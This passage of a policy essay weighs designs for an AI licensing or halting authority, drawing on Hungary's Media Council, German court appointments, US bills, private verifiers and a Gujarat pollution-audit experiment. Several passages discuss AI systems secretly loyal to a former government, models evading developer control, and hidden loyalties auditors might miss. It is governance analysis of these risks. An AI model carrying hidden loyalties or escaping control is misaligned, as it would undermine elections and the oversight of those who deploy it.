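| Partisan board | Insulation protects the faction | Insulation is useless if they are allies, but may help if they are rivals |

Suppose the board has a chance *f* of being fair, the government has a chance *a* of being abusive, and the two are independent. Insulation helps when the board is fair and the government is abusive, which has probability *f* × *a*. It does harm when the board is partisan and the government is not abusive, which has probability (1 − *f*) × (1 − *a*). Leaving aside the mixed case of a partisan board and an abusive government, insulation is more likely to help than to harm only if *f* + *a* is greater than 1. With invented values of 0.7 for *f* and 0.2 for *a*, it would help 14% of the time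 and do harm 24% of the time.

A supporter of insulation can reply that an unchecked abusive government would do more damage than an entrenched partisan board. If it did five times as much, insulation would be worth having even with these numbers. Much of the disagreement is about that ratio. The two risks are also probably linked, since a party willing to abuse AI would probably appoint partisans too.

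### When parties choose to insulate an agency

The political scientist Terry Moe argued that parties and interest groups insulate agencies because they fear losing power. A group that controls the government today knows that its opponents may inherit any agency it creates, so it writes detailed statutes, limits political oversight and gives courts a larger role, even though this makes the agency work less well. Moe expected this to succeed in the United States, where laws are hard to repeal because so many people can block a new one. In a parliamentary system, the next majority can simply change the law.

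*Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) turns this theory into a game between two groups that gain and lose power at random. Each can insulate its programme once, when it first wins office. Insulation makes the programme less valuable but permanently prevents opponents from removing it.

In a simplified version of the theory, a programme is worth 100 a year to the party that created it, or 60 if insulated, and opponents cancel any uninsulated programme when they take office. A party that expects to govern 80% of the time would average 80 a year without insulation, so it does not insulate. Its rival expects to govern 20% of the time and would average only 20, so it insulates and gets 60. If their chances were equal, both would average 50 without insulation, so both would insulate, but neither would if insulation cut the programme's value to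 40. The theory therefore predicts insulation mainly by parties with poor electoral prospects, or by both sides when elections are close and insulation reduces a programme's value only slightly.

Parties might also simply leave each other's programmes alone. In de Figueiredo's model, a party in office can be relied on to do this only if:

*v* ≥ 1 − *d* × *q*

*v* is what a party gets when both sides' programmes continue, compared with 1 for having only its own. *d* is the weight it gives the next period relative to this one, and *q* is its rival's chance of winning. If *d* is 0.9 and elections are even (*q* = 0.5), *v* must be at least 0.55 for the party to choose restraint. If the rival has only a 20% chance (*q* = 0.2), *v* must be at least 0.82. A dominant party has little reason for restraint because it seldom expects to need the same from its rival.

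In the version he published in 2002, de Figueiredo concludes that where many people can block legislation, only electorally weak groups will insulate their policies, and that the conditions for doing so are rare. His example of the opposite case is the Federal Radio Commission of 1927. Broadcasters and listeners both wanted the commission and expected no serious opponents, so Congress gave it broad discretion and few protective procedures. The example fits his theory, but he chose it to illustrate his model.

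Researchers have used statistics to study related choices in American states. De Figueiredo (2003), in *Budget institutions and political insulation*, used data from 1865 to 1994 to study why legislatures let governors veto individual spending items, and found that fiscal conservatives were most likely to propose this power. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) summarize this and later work as showing that legislative coalitions give power to friendly executives, or add complex procedures, when their electoral prospects are weak. None of these studies concerned a body that licenses a technology.

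Insulation does not guarantee survival either. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1985 and the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, although both were independent commissions (Lewis 2004, *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*).

### Hungary's Media Council from 2010 to 2026

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in April 2010. By the end of that year it had replaced the old broadcasting board, to which each party in parliament had sent members, with a five-member Media Council. A committee in which each party's vote was weighted by its share of seats nominated the candidates, and parliament elected them to nine-year terms by a two-thirds vote. Fidesz could therefore choose all five members alone, even though the rules seemed to require broad agreement. The chair, Annamária Szalai, was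 a former Fidesz member of parliament.

The council's best-known licensing case shows why partisanship is so hard to prove as misconduct. It concerned Klubrádió, a Budapest talk station that often criticized the government. In 2011 the council awarded the station's frequency to another company, and Klubrádió spent about two years in court getting it back. In 2020 the council refused to renew Klubrádió's licence because the station had filed some reports on its programming late, and it moved online in February 2021. The lapses were real and Hungarian courts upheld the refusal, but the European Commission considered it disproportionate and took Hungary to the EU's highest court.

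The council could also veto media mergers. In 2011 it blocked two foreign publishers, Ringier and Axel Springer, from merging their Hungarian businesses. In 2017 it stopped the broadcaster RTL from buying the company behind 24.hu, a large news site. Either decision might have been a sincere attempt to keep ownership diverse. But in 2018 pro-government owners gave more than 400 news outlets to a single foundation. This was the largest concentration of all, and the council never had to rule on it because the government exempted the deal from review by declaring it to be of national strategic importance.

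Fidesz renewed its control well before it lost power. It refilled the ordinary seats in late 2019. Monika Karas, who had become chair after Szalai's death in 2013, resigned in autumn 2021, although her term ran into 2022. By then, opposition parties had united for the election due the following April. Karas's successor, András Koltay, received a nine-year term that would have lasted until late 2030.

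The timing of Koltay's appointment fits Moe's theory, since an election that Fidesz might lose was only months away. The original law of 2010 fits less well, because Fidesz had just won overwhelmingly and, according to the theory, a strong party would not bother to insulate an agency. Fidesz probably did so because it gave up almost nothing. The groups in Moe's theory restrict their own agency with procedures, whereas Fidesz gave trusted people long terms and wide discretion.

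Hungary fell from 23rd place in Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index in 2010 to 74th in 2026, according to The Star's *Orban's media empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat* (2026). Orbán's government denied putting pressure on the media. The media council was only one cause of the decline. Businessmen friendly to Orbán also bought media outlets, and his government controlled the state broadcaster.

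### What happened when Fidesz lost

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won a constitutional majority in the April 2026 election, as Reuters' *Hungary's Tisza party submits bill to overhaul public media* (2026) reported. Hungary's constitution requires a two-thirds vote to change the media authority's rules, so with an ordinary majority Tisza would have faced a council of Fidesz nominees until at least late 2028.

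Instead, Tisza removed them within weeks. It introduced a bill on 12 June, and parliament passed it by 145 votes to 39 on 23 June, according to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament adopts media law, effectively abolishing current public media* (2026). Sorbán explains in *Comprehensive structural reform of public service broadcasting* (2026) that the law ended every council member's term on 27 June. The law did not require proof that any member had done wrong.

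Fidesz objected that the public had not been consulted. The International Press Institute, a press freedom group, accepted the haste in its *Hungary* (2026) and called the law an effort to dismantle a "politically captured media system". The Committee to Protect Journalists was also hopeful in its *Hungary's initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* (2026), but asked for lasting protection from all political interference.

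Orbán's government had used much the same method when it abolished the office of Hungary's data protection commissioner at the end of 2011, well before the commissioner's six-year term was over. The EU's highest court ruled in 2014 that this had broken EU law. People who approve of Tisza's law but disapprove of Orbán's therefore have to rely on a judgement about the officials removed.

The new council has a chair and six other members, three proposed by government parties and three by the opposition. The chair serves for five years. The others serve for at most four and leave when a new parliament convenes, as 444's *Polyák Gábort választották a Médiatanács elnökének* (2026) reported. These shorter terms prevent Tisza from leaving behind a full council of its own, but they also tie the council's membership to each election.

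Tisza chose the chair more openly than Fidesz had. Eleven applicants presented their plans in public, and professional organisations approved four of them. The media lawyer Gábor Polyák then beat his closest rival by 130 points to 127 in the parliamentary committee's scoring, according to Népszava's *Polyák Gábort javasolta a Médiatanács elnökének az Országgyűlés eseti bizottsága*.

The opposition seats have caused more trouble. A parliamentary committee had backed all six proposed members, but on 22 September parliament rejected the nominees of Fidesz and its ally, the Christian Democratic KDNP. It elected Tisza's three nominees and the nominee of Mi Hazánk, a far-right opposition party. Even so, Mi Hazánk's leader accused Magyar of telling government members at the last moment to vote the other two down, according to MTI's *Megválasztották a médiatanács elnökét és négy tagját* (2026). The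 KDNP said in Infostart's *Megalakult a médiatanács, de nem választották meg az összes tagot* (2026) that parliament had never before rejected party nominees backed by a committee.

The same two nominees lost again in October, by 131 votes to 52 and 127 to 53. Each needed two-thirds of the members present (Infostart, *Lezajlott a szavazás a Médiatanács tagjairól*, 2026), so neither could win without Tisza's votes. Parliament again rejected a Fidesz candidate on 24 November. Fidesz politician Alexandra Szentkirályi accused Tisza of building one-party control of the media (Grica, *Egypárti médiakontroll kiépítésével vádolja a Tiszát Szentkirályi Alexandra*, 2026).

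Tisza gave its reasons in September, when it refused opposition candidates for a separate board that oversees public broadcasting. One of its politicians said it could not accept anyone who had taken an active part in the propaganda of the previous 16 years (Népszava, *Megszavazta a parlament a Független Közmédia Testület szakmai és kormánypárti tagjait*, 2026). That may be a fair objection to particular people, but it lets the majority decide which of its opponents are acceptable, as Fidesz could after 2010. Mi Hazánk's seat and the open contest for chair are evidence that Tisza is not simply repeating what Fidesz did. The new council's treatment of stations loyal to Fidesz will be a better test of this than its membership.

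Removing the council did not undo its work. Fengler (2026) notes in *Hungary after Orbán* that the media system Orbán restructured still has effects after the change of government. A station that lost its frequency years ago has also lost listeners and advertisers.

### Why cross-party appointment lasted in Germany

Germany also uses a two-thirds rule to choose the judges of its Federal Constitutional Court, and the rule has produced a balanced court for decades. The court is not a regulator, but politicians choose its members for long terms and it can overrule the government. Each chamber of parliament elects half of the 16 judges by a two-thirds vote, and they serve for 12 years and cannot be re-elected. The two largest political groups, the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats, long divided the nominations between them and accepted each other's candidates if they were moderate.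 Later they gave some of the seats to smaller parties.

Hungary's experience shows that the two-thirds voting rule alone cannot explain Germany's restraint. No German party has ever held two-thirds of the seats in the lower chamber, so each needed its rivals' votes. Both large parties also expected to spend time in opposition. Vacancies came up regularly, so a party that broke the bargain would soon face retaliation. These conditions are close to those under which de Figueiredo's model predicts restraint.

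Germany's two-thirds rule for electing judges is in an ordinary statute, so a governing majority could have tried to abolish it at any time. No majority did, which suggests that the parties valued the bargain itself. The court's popularity and the country's memory of dictatorship probably also helped preserve the rule, but one country's history is not enough to separate these causes.

The bargain is now under strain because the two groups together no longer hold two-thirds of the lower chamber. In July 2025 Christian Democratic members refused to support a Social Democratic nominee, who later withdrew. The chamber filled the vacancies that September, with another candidate in her place.

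Party balance can also stop a body from acting. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, with no more than three held by one party, and needs four votes for most important decisions. It has often deadlocked along party lines. A deadlock on an AI board would block every new model if models needed the board's license, but would block none if the board could only halt systems.

### How long a party can hold a board after losing power

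Suppose an AI board has five members with five-year terms, and one seat becomes vacant at the end of each year. If the other party holds every seat when a new president takes office, the president has to wait three years to fill the three seats needed for a majority.

A party that has governed for eight years will have filled every seat, since doing so takes only five years. Its successor therefore waits three years for a majority. The wait would also be three years if the parties alternated every four years. The outgoing party would have appointed four of the five members, and the fifth, from the incoming president's own party, would be the first whose term expired, so the new president's party would gain no seat by filling that vacancy. The party that lost the last presidential election would then control the board for three years out of every four.

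A limit of three members from any one party shortens a new president's wait for a majority. After a long period of one party's rule, the board would be split three to two, so the new president would need to replace only one member of the former governing party. If the order of vacancies is random, the chance of gaining a majority is 60% after one year and 90% after two, and the average wait is 1.5 years. The limit works less well if presidents fill the other party's seats with people who belong to it in name only.

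A new majority waits longest to replace a regulator's board when all the members are appointed at once for nine-year terms. If a parliament makes these appointments shortly before an election, the board outlasts the next two four-year parliaments, so the party that chose the members could lose both elections and still control the regulator throughout.

| Design of the board | Wait for a majority if members are protected | Wait if the new leader can dismiss them at will |
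|---|---|---|
| Five-year terms, one vacancy a year, no party limit | 3 years | Until replacements take office |
| The same, with at most three members from one party | 1.5 years on average, 3 at most | Until replacements take office |
| Nine-year terms, all appointed just before an election | More than 8 years | Until replacements take office |

If a leader can dismiss board members at will, a captured board can be replaced with almost no wait, although a hostile legislature might delay the replacements. But an abusive leader could use the same power to replace a fair board just as quickly.

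Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, American presidents can dismiss the members of a commission that licenses AI. A party that filled such a commission with partisans before losing the White House could therefore expect to keep them there only until the next inauguration. This weakens the argument that a departing party could entrench itself in the commission, and also the argument that the commission would check a president. A departing party could still entrench itself in countries that enforce protection from dismissal, and perhaps in American states whose law allows such protection.

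### What a captured AI board could do

A party that controlled a licensing board could put its opponents at a disadvantage without forbidding them anything. The board could review a friendly developer's models first, ask a rival for another round of tests, or interpret the same result differently for each. Because delay is expensive, developers would learn which party to please without being told.

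The board could also let friendly police forces or campaign consultants use a model without some safeguards while calling the same access too risky for journalists or opposition parties. If its party still held the presidency, the board could ignore signs that officials were misusing AI, and its approval would make their conduct look legitimate.

After the party lost an election, the board could obstruct the new government by delaying AI systems that the government wanted to use. It could also decline to look for hidden loyalties in systems that the old government had installed. That may be the most dangerous possibility, because secretly loyal AI systems might help return the party to power, something an ordinary partisan board can only wait for.

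Fast technical change makes a board's delays more harmful. Suppose a captured board holds up a rival's product for four months. A drug with ten years of sales ahead of it loses about 3% of that time, while an AI model that a newer one will replace in a year loses a third. Over three years, the favoured developer could use the extra income to train several more generations of models, and a fair board might be unable to restore competition afterwards.

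Rapid AI progress can also weaken a captured board. A developer with political protection may still fall behind foreign rivals, and a threshold the board set to suit its friends may soon cover the wrong models. A three-year wait matters most if the developer that leads during those years gains a lasting advantage, for instance by automating AI research or supplying the systems that run the armed forces. If the lead keeps changing hands, three years of favouritism would do harm, but a later board could correct much of it.

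## Whether dividing the regulator's authority solves the problem

A faction that captures a single AI regulator gains all of its powers. Legislators could divide those powers so that anyone who wanted to misuse them would have to control several bodies. American lawmakers, companies and writers have suggested four main ways to do this.

| Design | Who can halt a model | Who can overrule the halt | Who can remove the decision-maker |
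|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifiers under a government office (the FRONTIER Act) | The commerce secretary | The secretary, after a hearing; a federal court in Washington once the order is final | The president, at will |
| Halts by court order only (Anthropic's draft bill) | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks | Appeals courts | Congress, by impeaching the judge |
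| An industry body like the one that polices stockbrokers | The body, if the law lets it | The Securities and Exchange Commission, then the courts | The body's own board, or the commission for misconduct |
| Expertise spread among Congress, states and courts | A judge, usually at a state's request | Appeals courts; Congress, by overriding state law | Voters, for most state attorneys general; rules for judges vary |

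### Licensed verifiers under the Commerce Department

Under third-party verification, a government licenses or recognises private or non-profit bodies to assess AI developers. This is central to the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The commerce secretary would appoint an under secretary for AI security, who would license the verifiers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier.

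Verifiers could demand unredacted records and inspect systems, including models that a developer uses only internally. At least every six months, they would report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer could not hide a bad report. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The verifier could not halt the model. Only the secretary could, without waiting for a verifier's report or needing the under secretary's agreement. An order would have two stages:

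- A provisional order requires only a preliminary judgement that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and lapses after 45 days at most. The developer can ask for a hearing, but the secretary decides the result.
- A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it by making a new finding.

A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. No court could review a provisional order unless the developer claimed that the law, or the secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. A company that believed the secretary was punishing it for its opinions, as Anthropic argued in March, would probably have to wait for the final order. By then its model might have been off the market for about twice as long as Fable 5 was in June.

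In return, the bill would bar anyone in the federal government, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this process, and a developer could sue over any attempt to bypass it. Under the bill, Lutnick might have had to explain his June order in writing. But a president could still cite another reason for an order, such as foreign competition, and the supply chain designation would still have been possible because it concerned what the government buys.

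The bill would create much less gatekeeping power than a licensing law, since developers would not need permission to release a model. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold that determines which models the law covers, but could not lower it. A more worrying clause would let an emergency order apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", so a secretary could leave a model available to some customers and deny it to others.

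The bill also offers little protection against an executive that misuses AI. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, cyberattacks, violent or dishonest acts by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It might also exclude a model secretly loyal to a chief executive, because the company that built the model would still control it.

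Verifiers would be harder to remove than the under secretary. The under secretary would have to make specific findings before revoking a verifier's licence, but the bill gives the under secretary no fixed term or protection from dismissal. State attorneys general, whom the president cannot dismiss, could receive the verifiers' reports and sue developers for breaking the reporting rules. They could not order a halt, and their lawsuits would pause if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations.

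The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026). As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would keep stricter state laws, but had not published a new text a week later. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

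### Halts that only a court can order

Anthropic's draft bill would have a judge, whom the president cannot dismiss, decide whether to suspend an AI model. Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that the company had been showing the draft to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model, and no other department or official could suspend one. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and serious enough to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in losses. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

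Anthropic has a reason to want a judge involved, since the executive branch forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June. Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. That fairly describes what happened in 2026, but the company would also profit from a law that made its models hard to stop.

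Critics objected mostly to how much the department would have to prove. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, among others. Calvin wrote that the department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, that the judge would not defer to the department's view, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. He thought a court might find it harder to stop a dangerous model under this bill than under existing law.

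Critics also objected to the harm thresholds, but these are the same as the FRONTIER Act's, and Cimino said Anthropic had taken them from California law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz argues that the attack on Hugging Face would not have triggered them. He may overstate the point, because the draft requires only a risk of great harm. Still, the department would have struggled to prove in July that a billion-dollar loss was imminent.

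Mowshowitz wants the government to take a dangerous model offline first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with AI may be permanent. Requiring a judge's approval does not rule this out. He notes that in workplace safety cases a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. A judge could therefore act within hours if the law required less proof at first and more at a full hearing a week or two later.

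A harder problem is that judges cannot start a case. A president who wanted to protect a favoured company could tell the commerce secretary not to go to court, and the draft would apparently stop states from halting models. The draft therefore guards against abusive halts but not against a government that ignores its allies' misconduct. Congress could reduce this danger by letting evaluators or state attorneys general bring cases too.

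The draft may not fully prevent abusive halts either. Cimino said it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If so, the Commerce Department could repeat its June order without asking a judge.

The evaluators would have to register with the department but would not need a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. He still called the draft "pretty reasonable", and accepted that someone who distrusts the executive might sensibly want weaker powers to halt models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who opposes regulation, said the draft's coverage could harm start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026), a Russian news report.

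In June Anthropic had published a tougher framework that would let governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and impose penalties tied to global revenue (The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). After the criticism in October, Cimino promised to revise the draft's treatment of state laws, reconsider its thresholds and find ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the draft as early and private.

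### An industry body modelled on FINRA

Hassabis's proposal, which Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella also praised, would give much of the work to a body like FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers, suspend them or expel them from the industry. Its staff are not government employees, so the president cannot fire them.

But the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose members the president can now dismiss, supervises almost everything FINRA does. It approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can remove its directors for misconduct. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that federal courts accept FINRA largely because of this supervision. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from expelling a broker until the commission had reviewed the decision. A similar AI body might have to wait for a government agency's review before it could shut out a developer, which would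 be a serious handicap in an emergency.

FINRA also enforces securities laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century, while an AI body would have few federal laws to enforce. Even with those laws and the commission's backing, FINRA has a mixed reputation. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately.

The number of companies also affects whether a regulator can afford to expel one. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms, so it can expel one without risking its budget. If five frontier developers paid equal fees to an AI body, expelling one would cost the body a fifth of its income.

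### Expertise for Congress, states and courts

The fourth design, proposed in Asterisk, would give technical help to institutions that already have authority outside the executive, rather than create a new regulator. Congress could revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which gave it scientific advice from 1972 until the office lost its funding in 1995. A federally funded network of engineers could help state attorneys general, state regulators and judges examine AI products.

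Whistleblowers would supply some of the evidence. Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, workers punished for reporting a danger would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided within 180 days, they could go to federal court. A hostile department could still issue a hasty decision before the deadline, but it would have to take a position in public.

States are already testing the limits of their authority. Mowshowitz reports that eight states are suing OpenAI and have asked for a ban on further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. The president cannot stop such a lawsuit by firing someone, and voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to Wilf-Townsend, and Connecticut is running a trial of state-approved verifiers.

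Asterisk acknowledges that spreading authority this way can slow down a good government as well as a bad one, and that some state experiments will fail. It suggests basing the network of engineers at the Federal Trade Commission, but this is a weak point because the president can now dismiss the commissioners. A network that states ran jointly would avoid this problem, though the states would have to fund it. Congress could also undo much of this design by overriding state laws, as both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would in part.

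### The case for private verifiers

Private verifiers appeal even to people who are not worried about presidential power, because government agencies struggle to pay for scarce engineers and often take years to change a rule. Wilf-Townsend adds that verifiers are somewhat insulated from the president. A president can direct an agency every day but can influence a verifier mainly when its licence or contract comes up for review. If the government makes a claim about a model and refuses to publish the evidence, as it did in June, a verifier that has tested the same model can tell the public whether the claim is plausible.

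He wants only a partial buffer, because an industry this important needs public control and because courts may object if private bodies exercise government power. He also warns that a badly designed system of verifiers could easily be worse than a good public agency.

Ball would make verification voluntary. A developer that met a private certifier's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over what customers do with its models. The government would authorize several certifiers, which could compete with different methods, and Ball includes safeguards to keep them from competing by being lenient. He doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough. But a voluntary system would do little to stop a company head who planned to seize power, because that person could choose not to join. Protection from lawsuits would also weaken an existing check on developers that did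 join.

In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, Andrew Freedman suggests that, now that presidents can dismiss an agency's heads, we should protect findings about AI systems instead of protecting officials. Competing verifiers would measure what the systems can do and how dangerous they are, and elected politicians would decide how to respond. If states, Congress and the public could all see the same findings, no president could suppress an inconvenient one.

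Freedman has an interest in this conclusion because he runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal, and he thanked Freedman in it. These connections don't make their arguments wrong, but agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

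Measuring and deciding are also harder to separate than Freedman suggests. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to judge whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risks enough for its expected benefits to outweigh them. That is the kind of decision Dahl thought experts had no special right to make. Congress could avoid this by setting the acceptable risk itself and asking verifiers only whether a model exceeded it.

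A commenter on Freedman's article asked what would make an administration respect a measurement it disliked. Freedman's answer is that verifiers would earn credibility over time. But a credible measurement can embarrass a government without obliging it to act, so the measurements would also need legal consequences, such as a rule that a judge must hear a case within days of a verifier's warning.

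Gadinis looks to accounting for a solution. In 1973, professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognize the committee's rules, so in 2001 a board replaced it, with full-time members who had to leave their firms and were paid by a separate foundation. Since 2009, a group of public regulators from several countries has had the power to veto appointments to the board but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

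An AI standards board could usefully copy the accounting board's rule that no single government chooses its members. But an accounting board never has to decide urgently whether to shut something down, and companies still pay the auditors who apply its standards. After Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts, Congress created a separate board to inspect American auditors, but people in government still controlled the inspectors. The Supreme Court weakened the board members' protection from dismissal in 2010, and the Securities and Exchange Commission removed the board's chairman in 2021.

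### What happened when polluters stopped paying their auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters who hires a verifier. Industrial plants there had to commission a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, followed 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

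- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of being paid by the plant.
- A separate team revisited some plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Under the new system, they were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. The worst polluters made most of the reductions.

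The researchers made all four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. The state regulator could also punish plants, which gave them a reason to clean up. Honest reports might have changed very little if the government had ignored them.

Under both American bills, developers would choose their own verifiers, as the firms in Gujarat did when the trouble arose there. Anthropic's draft is closer to Gujarat's old system because its evaluators would not need a licence. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. It would also let the under secretary order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings, similar to the repeat visits in Gujarat. Competition alone would not fix the problem, since verifiers compete to please whoever hires them.

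Congress could require every large developer to pay into a common fund and accept a verifier chosen by lottery. A lottery would protect against abuse by the president as well as the companies, because an official who assigned verifiers could send a lenient one to a friend and a hostile one to a critic. A meaningful lottery would need enough qualified verifiers, and few people have the skills to check a frontier model.

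AI models are also harder to audit than chimney emissions. A second team can check a pollution auditor's honesty by repeating the reading the next morning. But if a verifier reports that a model has no hidden loyalties, a second team may also fail to find any that exist.

### A worked example with three bodies

Suppose three bodies can each judge whether a model is too dangerous. Each has a 10% chance of being corrupted, in which case it would support an abusive halt. Each also has a 20% chance of failing to act on a real danger. These numbers are invented, and for now the bodies fail independently.

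If any one body can halt a model, an abusive halt is possible unless all three are honest:

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or about 27%.

If two must agree, an abusive halt is possible only when at least two are corrupted:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

The ranking is reversed for real dangers. When any one body can act, a danger gets through only if all three fail, which happens 0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8%, of the time. When two must agree, it gets through if at least two fail:

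3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%.

| Who has to support a halt | Abusive halt is possible | Real danger is missed |
|---|---|---|
| A single body | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of three bodies | 27% | 0.8% |
| Any two of three bodies | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| Both of two bodies | 1% | 36% |

The best argument for dividing authority is that requiring two of three bodies to agree to a halt leads to fewer abusive halts and fewer missed dangers than relying on a single body. Simply adding vetoes doesn't achieve both, since requiring two out of two bodies to agree nearly eliminates abusive halts but misses more than a third of real dangers.

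The FRONTIER Act most resembles the single-body arrangement, because the secretary decides alone and a court can correct the decision only afterward. Anthropic's draft most resembles the arrangement in which two bodies must agree, because the department has to ask a judge, who has to agree. Real judges may be harder to corrupt than the example assumes, but a demanding standard of proof could make them miss more dangers.

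The example assumes that a corrupt body wants to halt models, but it might instead protect a favoured company by refusing to act. If any one body can halt a model, the company is protected only when all three are corrupt, which has a 0.1% chance. If two must agree, two corrupt bodies are enough to protect it, and the chance is again 2.8%. Someone mainly worried about presidents and company heads misusing AI together should therefore prefer to let any one body act, while someone mainly worried about officials harassing developers should prefer to require two.

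Congress could combine the rules by letting any one body order a short pause and requiring two to extend it. An abusive pause would still be possible 27% of the time, but it would do less damage. A seven-day pause would cost $70 million for the model in the earlier example, which earns $10 million a day, compared with $900 million for a 90-day delay. A body could still harass a company with repeated pauses unless the law limited it to one pause on the same facts, as the FRONTIER Act does for provisional orders.

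### When the bodies fail together

All these benefits depend on the three bodies failing for separate reasons. Suppose instead that half of each body's failures come from something that affects all three at once, such as a president who appoints all their heads. Each body is still corrupted 10% of the time. There is now a 5% chance that all three are corrupted together, and otherwise each has a 5.26% chance of being corrupted by itself. If two must agree, the chance that an abusive halt is possible becomes:

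0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.0526² × 0.9474 + 0.0526³) ≈ 0.058.

That is about 6%, twice the earlier figure. Missed dangers increase much more if any one body can act. If half of the failures to notice a danger have a shared cause, all three bodies miss it about 10% of the time instead of 0.8%. If every failure has a shared cause, the three bodies do no better than one, whichever voting rule Congress chooses.

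In the United States, the president is the hardest shared influence to remove when dividing a regulator's authority. For-cause protection no longer covers officials with executive power, so three federal agencies that could halt models would all answer to the president. Congress cannot solve this by appointing the heads of one agency itself, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Separating authority from the president therefore requires giving some of it to judges, state officials or private bodies. A law that divides power among federal offices while overriding the states could leave authority more concentrated than before.

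Bodies with different appointers can still depend on the same funders. If the same five developers pay every verifier, all the verifiers have reason to avoid a reputation for strictness. A common fund weakens that incentive, although whoever controls the fund could then pressure all of them. Experts with the same training may also overlook the same danger, even if nobody pays or threatens them.

The test with planted loyalties would measure a single regulator's skill, but it could also show how independent three bodies are if they all examined the same 50 compromised models. If each body missed ten and their mistakes were unrelated, the number of loyalties missed by all three would average 0.4 (50 × 0.2³). If all three missed eight of those ten in common, they would be acting almost as a single body, and hiring people who use different methods would help more than creating a fourth body.
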